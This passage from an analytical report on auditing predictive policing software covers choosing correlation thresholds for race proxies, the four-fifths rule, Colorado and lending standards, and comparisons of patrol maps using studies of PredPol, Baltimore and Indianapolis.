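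The same disagreement could arise over a patrol model. The full robbery model in city A scored between 0.897 and 0.916, with an average of 0.907. A reduced model that scored 0.900 would pass if it had to fall within that range, but fail if it had to match the average. Relman Colfax's approach, which uses the range, makes more sense here, since a department that retrained the full model could easily get 0.900 by chance. But it rewards weak testing, because a test on little data produces a wider range of uncertainty, which permits larger losses.

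### Looser limits for costlier crimes

Einarsson and colleagues tried three thresholds partly because some crimes do more damage than others. They reasoned that a city might tolerate more correlation with race in a model of shootings than in a model of theft, because missing a shooting is worse. They took the idea from the RAND Corporation's estimates of the cost of crime.

The researchers also concede that their way of accounting for the cost of crimes may not be satisfactory. Costs vary by orders of magnitude between crimes, so they could not build them directly into the constants. Their loosest threshold permits a combined value of gain and correlation about eight times as high as the strictest, a small difference if one crime costs a thousand times as much as another. They call for more work on how to account for cost.

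A more basic objection is that the cost of a crime is a reason to keep a feature only if removing it would let more of that crime happen. In most of the ResourceRouter models, removing flagged features hardly changed the AUC. Where removing them does not reduce predictive performance, even a very costly crime is no reason for a looser limit.

Suppose keeping the poverty rate in the model would put two more robberies a year inside the patrolled cells, and patrols prevent one robbery in ten. Keeping it would then prevent a fifth of a robbery a year. A department could multiply that by the cost of a robbery and compare the result with the burden of the extra patrols on residents, such as more stops and fines. Estimates of the cost of crime leave that burden out. The burden may also be heaviest when patrols target violent crime, if officers looking for guns stop more people than officers deterring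 bicycle thieves.

A loose limit for one crime can also undo a strict limit for another, because ResourceRouter combines its crime models into one patrol map. If a strict limit removes poverty from the theft model but a loose one keeps it in the robbery model, poverty still influences the map. The robbery model also counts for more than the theft model, because ResourceRouter gives violent crime more weight.

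### Working back from the patrol map

A city can instead decide how unequal a patrol map it will accept. From that limit, the auditor works out how closely the model's scores may track race, and then how closely its features may.

The best-known limit of this kind is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978 as a guideline for hiring. Under the rule, it is a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 0.8 times the rate of another. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connected the rule to how well an algorithm can predict a person's group from the other features.

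They measure prediction by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates for the two groups. Random guessing gives 50%. Suppose an employer hires a share $\beta$ of minority applicants and $1.25\beta$ of majority applicants, so the ratio is exactly 0.8. Someone who knows only the decisions can guess that everyone hired belongs to the majority and everyone rejected to the minority. That guess is wrong for the $\beta$ of minority applicants who got the job and for the $1 - 1.25\beta$ of majority applicants who did not, so its balanced error is

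$$\frac{\beta + (1 - 1.25\beta)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

The employer made the decisions from the features, so the features must allow a guess at least this good. If the best possible prediction has a higher error than this, no way of using those features to select at that rate can break the four-fifths rule. An auditor can therefore certify a set of features without seeing the employer's algorithm. Feldman and colleagues tried the method on three data sets, covering firefighters' promotion exams, credit and income. None of the three types of model they used broke the rule on certified data.

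For patrols, selection means more police, and mostly white cells will usually have the lower selection rate. Suppose a city has 1,000 mostly white cells and 1,000 mostly Black ones, and the department flags 40 of the first group and 50 of the second for patrol. The rates are 4% and 5%, so their ratio is 0.8. With $\beta = 0.04$, the rate for mostly white cells, the limit on the balanced error is 49.5%, barely below the 50% expected from guessing.

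In a segregated city, any useful set of features will predict race far better than that, so the auditor will almost never issue a certificate. The test would be unreliable even if the features contained no information about race. With 1,000 independent cells in each group, chance alone typically moves the measured error by about 1.1 percentage points, twice the distance between the limit and 50%. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes uninformative as the selection rate approaches zero. When an employer selects 40% of minority applicants, the limit is a much more usable 45%.

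*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the result to ratios other than 0.8. For a ratio of $\tau$, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If a city let the department flag mostly Black cells twice as often as mostly white ones, $\tau$ would be 0.5. At a flag rate of 4%, the limit would still be 48%.

### Why a cut at 0.5 on each feature is not enough

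The same patrol map shows how little a correlation threshold says about a rare outcome. With equal numbers of cells in each group, the correlation between group and flag is

$$\frac{p_B - p_W}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{0.05 - 0.04}{2\sqrt{0.045 \times 0.955}} \approx 0.02$$

where $p_B$ and $p_W$ are the flag rates for mostly Black and mostly white cells and $p$ is the overall rate. A map at the limit of the four-fifths rule therefore has a correlation with race that Cohen's scale would not even call small. If all 90 flagged cells were mostly Black, the correlation would still be only 0.22, because the other 1,910 cells would be split almost evenly between the groups.

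The ratio also depends on which outcome is compared. In that extreme case, 100% of mostly white cells and 91% of mostly Black cells are not flagged. A department that treated "no patrol" as the favourable outcome would report a ratio of 0.91 and pass the four-fifths rule, even though every patrol is in a mostly Black cell. The auditor should compare the rates of the rare outcome, which here is being flagged.

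Scores correlate with race more strongly than flags do because scores vary across all the cells. The table shows what happens if the department flags the 90 highest-scoring cells and the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Correlation between score and group | Mostly white cells flagged | Mostly Black cells flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 36 | 54 | 0.67 |
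| 0.30 | 18 | 72 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 6 | 84 | 0.07 |

A feature whose correlation with race is 0.49 would pass a threshold of 0.5. If a model ranked cells by that feature alone, the department would flag mostly Black cells 14 times as often as mostly white ones. For the department to flag mostly white cells at least 0.8 times as often as mostly Black ones, the correlation could be no higher than about 0.05.

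Real models spread their weight over many features, so each one can have a higher correlation than the score may have. In a linear model, the correlation between the score and race is a sum with one part for each feature:

$$\text{corr}(\hat{Y}, Z) = \sum_i r_i\sqrt{\text{Infl}_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the correlation, including its sign, between race and the feature's term in the model, and $\text{Infl}_i$ is the term's influence as Yeom and colleagues define it. The formula is exact even when features overlap.

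The sum shows when a threshold of 0.5 is reasonable. A feature with a correlation of 0.5 and an influence of 0.01 contributes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, which is just low enough to keep the ratio at 0.8 if the rest of the score is unrelated to race. At an influence of 0.06 the highest safe correlation is about 0.20, and at an influence of 0.25 it is 0.10. But six features that each contribute 0.05 bring the total to 0.30, and for that total the table shows 18 mostly white cells and 72 mostly Black ones.

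In the railway city example, only two features, each of which would have passed a cut at 0.5, produced a score that correlated at 0.87 with the Black share. The poverty term contributed 0.46 of that correlation and the railway term 0.41.

Boosted trees don't have a separate term for each feature, but the sum still works if the auditor splits the score into the census component from the swapping test and everything else. The two contributions then show how much of the link with race comes through census features and how much through crime counts, distances and coordinates. The limit of 0.05 is a rough guide because it assumes bell curves, but the department patrols only the highest-ranked cells. Two groups can have the same average score and very different numbers of cells at the top, so the auditor still has to count the flagged cells.

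A model can pass tests of its individual features and still produce racial disparities in its decisions. Relman Colfax found no evidence that single variables in Upstart's model acted as close proxies for race, but it found approval disparities for Black applicants large enough to require a search for alternatives.

### Changing the features instead of deleting them

Feldman and colleagues also propose repairing a feature instead of keeping it unchanged or removing it. The repair gives the feature the same distribution in every group while preserving each case's rank within its own group. Suppose a mostly white area with a poverty rate of 15% and a mostly Black area with a rate of 35% are each poorer than 90% of the areas in their own group. Full repair changes both rates to 25%. Half repair moves each rate halfway there, to 20% and 30%. After full repair, the poorest Black areas still rank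 above other Black areas, but poverty alone no longer distinguishes Black areas from white ones.

The strength of the repair, from 0 to 1, replaces the threshold, and a city could increase it until the flag rates reached an acceptable ratio. However, the procedure repairs each feature separately, so combinations of features could still reveal race. It also requires the developer to use race when preparing the data, and Einarsson and colleagues object that altered features make it harder to explain what drives a prediction. The repaired poverty rate of 25% is also not the actual rate in either area.

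### What the acceptable ratio leaves open

Starting from the outcome still requires an arbitrary number, but the number is now a ratio of patrols, which residents and council members can argue about, rather than a correlation, which few people can picture. There is no special reason to use 0.8 for patrols. If robberies really were twice as common in a city's mostly Black cells, a department could meet that ratio only by leaving some high-robbery cells without patrols, and the people robbed there would mostly be Black. If the difference came from uneven recording, even a ratio of 0.8 would be too lenient.

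A department can also reach any ratio by crude adjustment. Yeom and colleagues describe a discriminatory police model whose operators lower the scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the averages match. The members whose scores stay the same are no better off. Similarly, a department could remove ten mostly Black cells from its patrol list at random, which would improve the ratio but do nothing for the cells that remain. A limit on the outcome therefore works best alongside a test of the features, since each can catch a problem that the other misses.

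### Numbers from insurance and lending

Colorado has come closest to writing a numerical proxy test into regulation. The Colorado General Assembly's law *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* then set out a test for life insurers, with a first report due in April 2024.

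Under the draft, an insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates using a regression that could control for age, gender, tobacco use and type of policy. The insurer would have to examine its variables if a group's rate differed from the white rate by at least 5 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.05. For premiums, the limit was 5% above the average instead of 5 percentage points. To examine the variables, the insurer would fit the model without race and then with it. If an outside variable's coefficient changed, the draft deemed that variable unfairly discriminatory.

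The last step is the test for omitted-variable bias, with a threshold of zero. Poverty would fail the test in the earlier example, where its coefficient dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, but it would also fail if the coefficient dropped only from 0.800 to 0.799. The American Academy of Actuaries objected that adding variables to a regression often changes the other coefficients anyway, but it didn't recommend a different threshold.

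The draft also treated similar facts differently depending on their source. Home ownership counted as outside data, so its coefficient had to pass the test, while income that an applicant stated on the form was exempt as a traditional factor.

The 5-point limit would be a poor choice for patrols. If a department flagged 21 of 1,000 mostly white cells and 69 of 1,000 mostly Black ones, the gap would be 4.8 points, so testing would stop even though the second rate is more than three times the first. For common outcomes, a limit on the difference can be stricter than a limit on the ratio. Approval rates of 90% and 80% differ by 10 points, which would trigger Colorado's variable test, but their ratio is 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

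Colorado never put these numbers into force. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to correct discrimination detected through tests that the Division is to establish. In October 2025, the Division had not yet adopted any tests, so in its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) it excused life insurers from describing them in that year's reports, but said it would expect descriptions in later years. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro, the version of 10 June 2026 instead keeps the waiver in place until the Division adopts testing rules, and extends it to car and health insurers.

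American lending uses a definition instead of a numerical threshold. Relman Colfax describes a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its correlation with a protected characteristic. Some of Upstart's variables were good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or older, but Relman Colfax did not judge them to be proxies for age because it found no evidence that their correlation with age was the main reason they predicted repayment. By that standard, a high correlation with race would not be enough to make the poverty rate a close proxy. In the regression example, race accounted for 0.3 of a coefficient of 0.8, or 38%, which is hard to call "largely".

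Relman Colfax noted in an earlier report of the series, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), that federal agencies had not prescribed exact methods for testing credit models. The firm also warned that its tests looked at single variables and could miss proxies that form when variables interact inside a machine-learning model.

Federal pressure to test lending outcomes has since weakened. Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing claims of disparate impact, which concern neutral practices with unequal effects (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also changed its lending rules to end liability for such effects. Two organisations sued over the change on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer,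 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. It was the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lenders' proxy reviews mostly rest on the prohibition of intentional discrimination, and none of the three changes that Rouzer lists is to that prohibition.

None of these rules covers police software, so an auditor who uses a threshold from one of them has to show that it suits an outcome as rare as a patrol flag.

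### Setting the threshold for an audit

The auditor should set the threshold before calculating any correlations for the city. An auditor who already knows that renting's correlation with race is 0.52 can find a respectable reason to set the threshold at 0.55 and keep renting, or at 0.5 and exclude it.

Besides the number, the written rule has to state the race measure, the size of the areas, the type of correlation, whether the correlation's sign counts, how to treat survey error, and what happens to a feature that fails. It should also state how much accuracy the department will give up and how it will measure the loss. Upstart and its monitor left open how to measure the loss until they had an alternative model to consider, and then could not settle it.

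The auditor can sensibly start with the ratio of flag rates that the city will accept, given outside evidence, such as victim surveys, about real differences in crime. The auditor can then convert that ratio into a rough limit on the correlation between scores and race, as in the table for 90 flagged cells, and use it to set a limit for each feature based on that feature's influence. Features that pass individually still need to be tested together.

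The auditor then repeats the audit with a stricter and a looser limit. The figures below are invented, and the correlations are with the Black share of the population.

| Feature | Correlation | Limit of 0.4 | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income | −0.62 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Share of homes rented | 0.52 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Poverty rate | 0.46 | Remove | Keep | Keep |
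| Burglaries in the past 364 days | 0.35 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Income and burglaries get the same result at every threshold, so the choice doesn't affect them. The results for renting and poverty do change, so the audit should name them and include a model retrained for each threshold, with its flag rates. If the rates for mostly white cells and for mostly Black cells are nearly the same across the three models, the choice of threshold made little difference to this map. If the rates differ widely between models, the city is choosing between patrol maps and should see all three before it decides.

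The audit record should state who chose the threshold, when they chose it, which alternatives they considered and their reasons. It should also state their interest in the result, since a company that sells the model has a reason to prefer a threshold that leaves the model unchanged. If anyone changes the threshold after seeing the correlations, the record should show both the old and new values and list the features that the change kept in or removed.

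## Checking whether the patrol map has changed

After census features are removed from a patrol model, the auditor has to compare the old and new maps to find out whether the scores depend less on race or the model still reproduces the old map from crime history and location. A steady AUC doesn't show which has happened. In a simulation of policing in Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* found no correlation between a system's accuracy and how equally it treated Black and white neighbourhoods.

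### Comparing the flagged cells

The auditor runs both models on the same shifts, ideally from a period neither model was trained on, and lists the cells each one flags. The simplest measure is overlap, the number of cells both models flag in a shift, averaged over all shifts.

An overlap figure means little without a baseline. Two sets of 50 cells drawn at random from 1,600 would share only one or two cells on average. Two versions of the original model, trained with all its features on different random samples, may share only 45. If the overlap after removing the census features is 44, the removal changed the map hardly more than retraining alone does.

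Overlap also says nothing about who lives in the cells that changed. For that, Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, published in 2018, give a measure of patrol per resident:

$$p_m = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{g \in K_t} z_g^m}{\sum_{g} z_g^m}$$

Here $K_t$ is the set of cells flagged on day $t$, $T$ is the number of days, and $z_g^m$ is the number of residents of group $m$ in cell $g$. The result is the average share of the group that lives in a flagged cell. It assumes that every flagged cell gets the same amount of patrol.

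The table compares an original model with three possible reduced models, all with the same AUC. The invented city has 100,000 Black and 200,000 white residents.

| | Original | Reduced model A | Reduced model B | Reduced model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cells shared with the original | 50 | 48 | 25 | 25 |
| Black residents in flagged cells | 6,000 | 5,900 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| White residents in flagged cells | 3,000 | 3,100 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
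| Black patrol per resident divided by white | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Model A reproduces the old map. Model B moves many patrols and narrows the racial gap in patrols. Model C replaces half of the cells with others whose residents have the same racial mix, so the gap does not change. An auditor who reported only the overlap with the old map would treat B and C as equally successful.

These figures describe where the software recommends patrols, and officers may go elsewhere. The Markup reported that in Plainfield, New Jersey, police records showed officers responding to less than 2% of the predictions they received from PredPol, although the records may have been incomplete. If a department logs the locations of its patrol cars, the auditor can replace each flag in the formula with the minutes officers spent in the cell.

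### Patrols compared with victims

Dividing patrols by population treats every resident as equally in need of police. A department may reasonably answer that patrols should go where more people are victims of crime. The auditor can check whether they do by comparing each group's share of the people in flagged cells with its share of reported victims.

Suppose half of the reported burglary victims in the invented city are Black. Under the original model, Black residents make up 67% of the people in flagged cells, which is 1.33 times their share of victims. For white residents the figure is 0.67. Black residents therefore get twice as much patrol per reported victim as white residents, and four times as much per resident. Under model B, Black residents get 20% less patrol per reported victim than white residents, but still 1.6 times as much per resident.

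Model B is therefore an improvement if the main concern is the burden of being policed, but it may overcorrect if the main concern is protection. If Black victims in the city report burglaries less often than white victims do, their true share of victims is above half, and model B leaves them even less protected than the figures suggest.

### Comparing errors

In any shift, a patrol model can err by flagging a cell where no crime occurs or by missing a cell where one does. Crime is so rare that the usual false-positive rate adds almost no information to the flag rate. For example, if the model flags 30 of a city's 500 mostly Black cells, and 2% of those flags coincide with a crime, the flag rate is 6% and the false-positive rate is 5.9%.

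The hit rate, the share of flagged cells where a crime was recorded during the shift, is more useful. If the hit rate is 3% in mostly white cells and only 2% in mostly Black cells, the model may be flagging mostly Black cells on weaker evidence. But a few mostly white cells with a great deal of crime, such as a shopping centre, can raise the white average even when the model treats all cells near the cut-off alike. Comparing only the cells that just made the list, for example those ranked 41st to 50th, is better. Those cells have few hits, so the comparison may need a year or more of shifts.

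To check for crimes that the patrols miss, the auditor calculates the share of burglaries in each group's areas that fell inside flagged cells, before and after the features are removed. Suppose the share stays at 15% in mostly white areas but drops from 20% to 12% in mostly Black ones. Removing the features has then hurt burglary victims in mostly Black areas, even though the citywide share may have changed only slightly. For both measures, the auditor should count only crimes that victims reported, because including those that officers discovered would make the flags look more accurate than they are.

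### Disparities without census features

PredPol never used census features, so its predictions show what can happen when a model relies only on crime records. In 2021 The Markup published the first independent study of its actual predictions in many cities. Reporters at the technology site Gizmodo had found the company's files on an unsecured server through a link on a Los Angeles police web page. The files held 7.8 million predictions, each for a 500-by-500-foot box that officers were meant to patrol on a particular shift. The journalists kept 5.9 million of them, covering the 38 American city and county agencies with at least six months of data and only the dates when each agency used the software.

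They counted the predictions in each census block group, then compared the whole jurisdiction with the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions and with the 5% that had the fewest.

| Group | Jurisdictions where the group's share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where it was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
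| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Households with incomes below $45,000 were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions.

The correlations were still weak. In the typical jurisdiction, the number of predictions in a block group had a Spearman correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of residents, 0.14 with the Latino share and −0.26 with the white share. An auditor who applied a correlation threshold of 0.5 to the model's output would have passed all three.

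Block groups are much larger than the boxes, so the journalists also looked inside 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher Black or Latino share than the typical block. This was true of 36 of the 46 block groups with a white majority. In one majority-white block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost everybody was Latino. An audit that uses only block-group figures can miss such disparities between neighbouring blocks. Block figures from the 2020 census are now available, but their privacy noise matters more in such small areas.

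Predictions for places where few people live can overstate how much policing nearby residents experience. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks and sports fields in affluent white neighbourhoods. The study counted these predictions towards the people living nearby, who may rarely have met the officers. A patrol audit can report cells with few or no residents separately.

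Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that if some neighbourhoods received more boxes, it was because residents reported more crime. The same objection applies to any study that compares patrols only with population, and The Markup's journalists couldn't answer it with their data. They couldn't check how often the predicted crimes happened, and they didn't compare each group's share of predictions with its share of victims. The study therefore shows a disparity in predictions, but not that it was larger than the disparity in crime.

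But MacDonald's explanation is incomplete. PredPol advised police not to predict drug offences, yet the software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. Those predictions can't have come from victims' reports. For other crimes, victims' willingness to report may have varied between neighbourhoods. MacDonald also called the data erroneous, partly because the police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and received duplicate predictions. The journalists kept the duplicates because the department had received them.

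Adam Schuessler, deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, called the use of PredPol "bias-by-proxy", according to the US magazine Criminal Legal News. The proxy was the history of recorded crime. If a department removed the census figures from ResourceRouter, the model would still use dozens of counts of past crime, so the department would have no reason to expect a more equal map than PredPol's.

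### Why the direction of a disparity can vary

A map based on crime records need not always lean towards Black neighbourhoods. The Baltimore simulation compared PredPol's published method with two versions of a simpler method that smooths past crimes into a heat map. One version used a month of records and the other used a year. None of the three used census data to make predictions.

Each day, the simulation placed 40 or 400 officers according to the predictions. It took the next day's crimes from Baltimore's actual crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance and three had 87.5%. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The simulation added the detected and reported crimes to the records and made new predictions, repeating this for 300 days from January 2019. The researchers ran every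 setting 20 times, both with all types of crime and with aggravated assault alone.

With assault records, the neighbourhoods that most often received more than their share of police were nearly all Black, apart from Downtown. With all crime records, PredPol's method most often over-policed majority-white neighbourhoods, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Patrols also shifted towards white neighbourhoods over time in most of the settings that used all crimes.

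That finding is more about how patrols shifted over time than about how many police each group received. Across most of the simulations, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average. When patrols start concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and shift towards the other's, the gap narrows, closes and may then reopen in the opposite direction. An auditor who tested the map in the middle of that shift would find almost no gap. It is therefore worth testing the map over several months, and separately for each type of crime.

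The researchers' main measure of proportionality divides each neighbourhood's share of police by its share of crime, then averages the ratios for Black and for white neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods with little crime can distort the average. Suppose a group has two neighbourhoods. The first has 1% of the city's crime and 4% of its patrols, and the second has 49% of the crime and 46% of the patrols. The ratios are 4 and 0.94, and their average is 2.47, which looks like severe over-policing. But together the two neighbourhoods have 50% of the crime and 50% of the patrols. An auditor can avoid this by adding up the patrols and crimes for each group before dividing.

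The simulation also treats Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of the city's crimes and applies the same reporting rate everywhere. It can therefore show how patrols would respond to those records, but not whether the records were already racially biased. Its results are a good reason to test each city and type of crime separately, but they are weak evidence about whom patrols in Baltimore would wrongly target.

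### What happens inside the flagged areas

A change in the map matters because patrols affect the places they visit. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, estimated those effects in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. Flagged boxes already have more crime than unflagged ones, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. To get around this, Jabri used a change that the police made on 20 November 2019.

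Until then, the day-shift map used assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, car break-ins and reports of gunfire. The police then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol's software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes that the software chose in the same way but officers were not told to patrol, while adjusting for each box's crime history.

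Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30% of the average of 9.3. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so it had probably not just moved next door. The 30% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a drop of about 60%.

The effect on arrests differed by race. Arrests of white people for robbery and aggravated assault fell in the flagged boxes, while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. This difference was only marginally significant in the boxes themselves (p = 0.085) but clearer when the surrounding boxes were included (p = 0.019). Arrests of Black people after traffic incidents appeared to rise. The racial gap in these arrests therefore widened while serious crime fell.

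Jabri had no data on where officers actually went. More reports of gunfire came from boxes on the map, which suggests that officers spent time there, but strictly speaking, the results measure the effect of telling officers to patrol a box. They cover one jurisdiction over about nine months.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles seems to show the opposite. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers in each division received a map with 20 boxes. An early version of PredPol's algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know whether the boxes came from the algorithm or the analyst.

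The Black, Latino and white shares of arrests didn't differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when analysts did, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. The rate of arrests per crime was about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, Foothill, it was lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on the analysts' days.

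The trial and Jabri's study compare different things, so both can be right. Jabri compared places on the map with similar places off it, while the Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, whose maps may have had racial effects of their own. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased, and that they had no data on stops or searches that didn't lead to arrest. The published article discloses that two of the three, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

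A department that has retrained its model can use the trial's design. It can alternate at random between the old and new maps, keep officers unaware of which they have, and compare stops, searches and arrests by race as well as reported crime. This would also capture what officers do when they arrive, which comparing the maps on paper would miss.

### Removing the racial pattern from the features

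If the map hasn't changed, removing still more features is not the only option. The auditor can keep a feature but subtract the part of it that follows race:

$$\tilde{X} = X - (a + bR)$$

Here $X$ is the feature, $R$ is the race measure, and $a + bR$ is the value of $X$ that a fitted line predicts from race. Suppose the line for poverty is $10 + 0.3R$, where $R$ is the percentage of the population that is Black. An area that is 80% Black with 36% poverty has an adjusted value of 2, because the line predicts 34%. An area that is 10% Black with 18% poverty has an adjusted value of 5, because the line predicts 13%. The second area therefore enters the model as the poorer one, although its poverty rate is half that of the first.

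In 2021 the statistician Emanuele Aliverti and colleagues published a version for data with many features. It replaces the whole table of features with a close approximation that has no linear relationship with race.

The cost in accuracy depends on how closely recorded crime itself follows race. If no feature has a linear relationship with race, neither do the scores of a linear model built from them. The largest share of the variation in recorded crime that such a model can explain is then

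$$1 - r^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between recorded crime and the race measure. In the St. Louis study described earlier, the correlation between gun violence and the Black share was 0.69, so the ceiling would be 52%. In a city where the correlation was 0.2, it would be 96%. The method therefore costs most where race and recorded crime are most closely related. Not all of that is a real loss, since some of the lost accuracy may have come from predicting label bias.

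Subtracting a straight-line fit removes only the linear relationship with race, and boosted trees can use any curved relationship that remains. The crime counts and map coordinates also have to be adjusted, because a model with an adjusted poverty rate and an unadjusted burglary count can still recover much of the racial pattern.

### Penalising unequal patrols

Mohler and colleagues act on the patrols directly. They start from a model like PredPol's but let each cell's background rate of crime depend on the number of Black, Hispanic and white residents, so race goes into the model openly. They then fit the model by maximising

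$$\log L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

The first term, the log-likelihood, measures how well the model fits the crime records. The sum is over the squared differences in patrol per resident between each pair of racial groups, and $\chi$ sets how heavily those differences count. With $\chi$ at 0, the result is the ordinary model. Raising $\chi$ makes patrols more equal but predictions worse.

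The researchers trained both versions on Indianapolis crime from 2012 and had each flag 50 cells a day in 2013. Depending on the crime, the ordinary model gave Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents 2 to 4 times as much. With the penalty, the three groups got nearly equal patrol per person for robbery and vehicle theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still got 20% to 35% more than white residents.

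The penalised model was substantially less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the predictive accuracy index, which divides the share of crimes in the flagged cells by the share of the city's area that those cells cover. (Willems's Amsterdam map would score about 7.) The ordinary model's index was 30% to 250% higher than the penalised model's. Even at the low end of that range, the penalised model's cells contained about 23% fewer crimes than the ordinary model's.

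The penalised model still scored between 6 and just over 15, compared with 1 for random patrols. The researchers suggest that it may beat human analysts, who scored below 3 in an earlier trial in Los Angeles. However, scores from different cities are not closely comparable.

The researchers leave open whether the ordinary model scores higher partly because of biased arrests, or whether the penalty takes patrols away from people who really are victims more often. PredPol never adopted the method, and MacDonald told The Markup that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

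### Replacing census features with mobility data

A third approach gives the model different information about neighbourhoods. Census figures describe the people who live in an area, but many crimes depend on who passes through it. Kadar and Pletikosa (2018), in *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction*, tested whether movement data could predict crime in New York City. They used venues and check-ins from the app Foursquare, subway entries and exits, and more than 340 million taxi trips.

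They predicted the yearly number of crimes in 2,154 census tracts. The table gives the best result from three tree-based methods, measured as the share of variation explained in tracts not used for training.

| Crime, 2015 | Census features only | Mobility features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand larceny | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Robbery | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Burglary | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
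| Assault | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Vehicle theft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Grand larceny, which includes pickpocketing, depends heavily on crowds, and mobility data predicted it far better than census data did. For the other four crimes, replacing the census features with mobility data would have made predictions considerably less accurate.

A patrol model has an easier task because it scores the same cells it was trained on. When Kadar and Pletikosa trained on 2014 data and predicted 2015 crime in the same tracts, the gap between mobility and census features almost disappeared. The mobility features explained 70% of the variation in robbery, compared with 72% for the census features, and 72% of the variation in assault, compared with 76%. Both explained 47% of the variation in burglary. Patrol models also use crime history, which neither set of features included, so the gap could be even smaller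 for them. But a yearly count for a tract is much easier to predict than crime during a single shift in a cell 250 metres wide.

The census features in the study included the Black and Hispanic shares of residents, which a patrol model wouldn't normally use. Some of the census features' advantage for robbery and assault may have come from this race data, so the comparison probably overstates what a department would lose by dropping poverty, renting and income.

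Kadar and Pletikosa didn't test whether the mobility features follow race, and some of them plausibly do. New York's yellow taxis work mainly in Manhattan and at the two big airports, and the people who check in on Foursquare are not a random sample of the city. A low number of taxi pick-ups could identify a Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn or Queens about as well as a high poverty rate does.

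## Deciding whether a flagged variable may stay

After an auditor shows that a variable is correlated with race and changes the patrol map, people who accept the findings can still disagree about whether a city should keep using it. They give different weight to protection from crime, the burden of being policed and the history behind the correlation.

In an invented city, the share of homes rented has a correlation of 0.6 with the non-white share of residents. The police use a model to flag 50 cells in each of three daily shifts. In a test year, the model flagged the right cell and shift for 240 burglaries with renting as an input, and for 232 without it. The two maps share 46 cells on average, so removing renting changes about four cells per shift.

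| | Four cells flagged only with renting | Four cells flagged only without it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white share of residents | 75% | 35% |
| Burglaries in a year during flagged shifts | 20 | 12 |
| Burglaries of non-white households | 15 | 4 |

Suppose patrols prevent three in ten burglaries, which is roughly the effect on serious crime that Jabri estimated for PredPol, with wide uncertainty. Keeping the renting variable would then prevent a net 2.4 burglaries a year, with 3.3 fewer against non-white households and 0.9 more against white households. Keeping it would also move about 4,400 patrols a year from the second set of cells to the first. If officers stop someone on one patrol in 50, and the people they stop have the same racial mix as the residents, they would stop about 35 more non-white people and 35 fewer white people a year.

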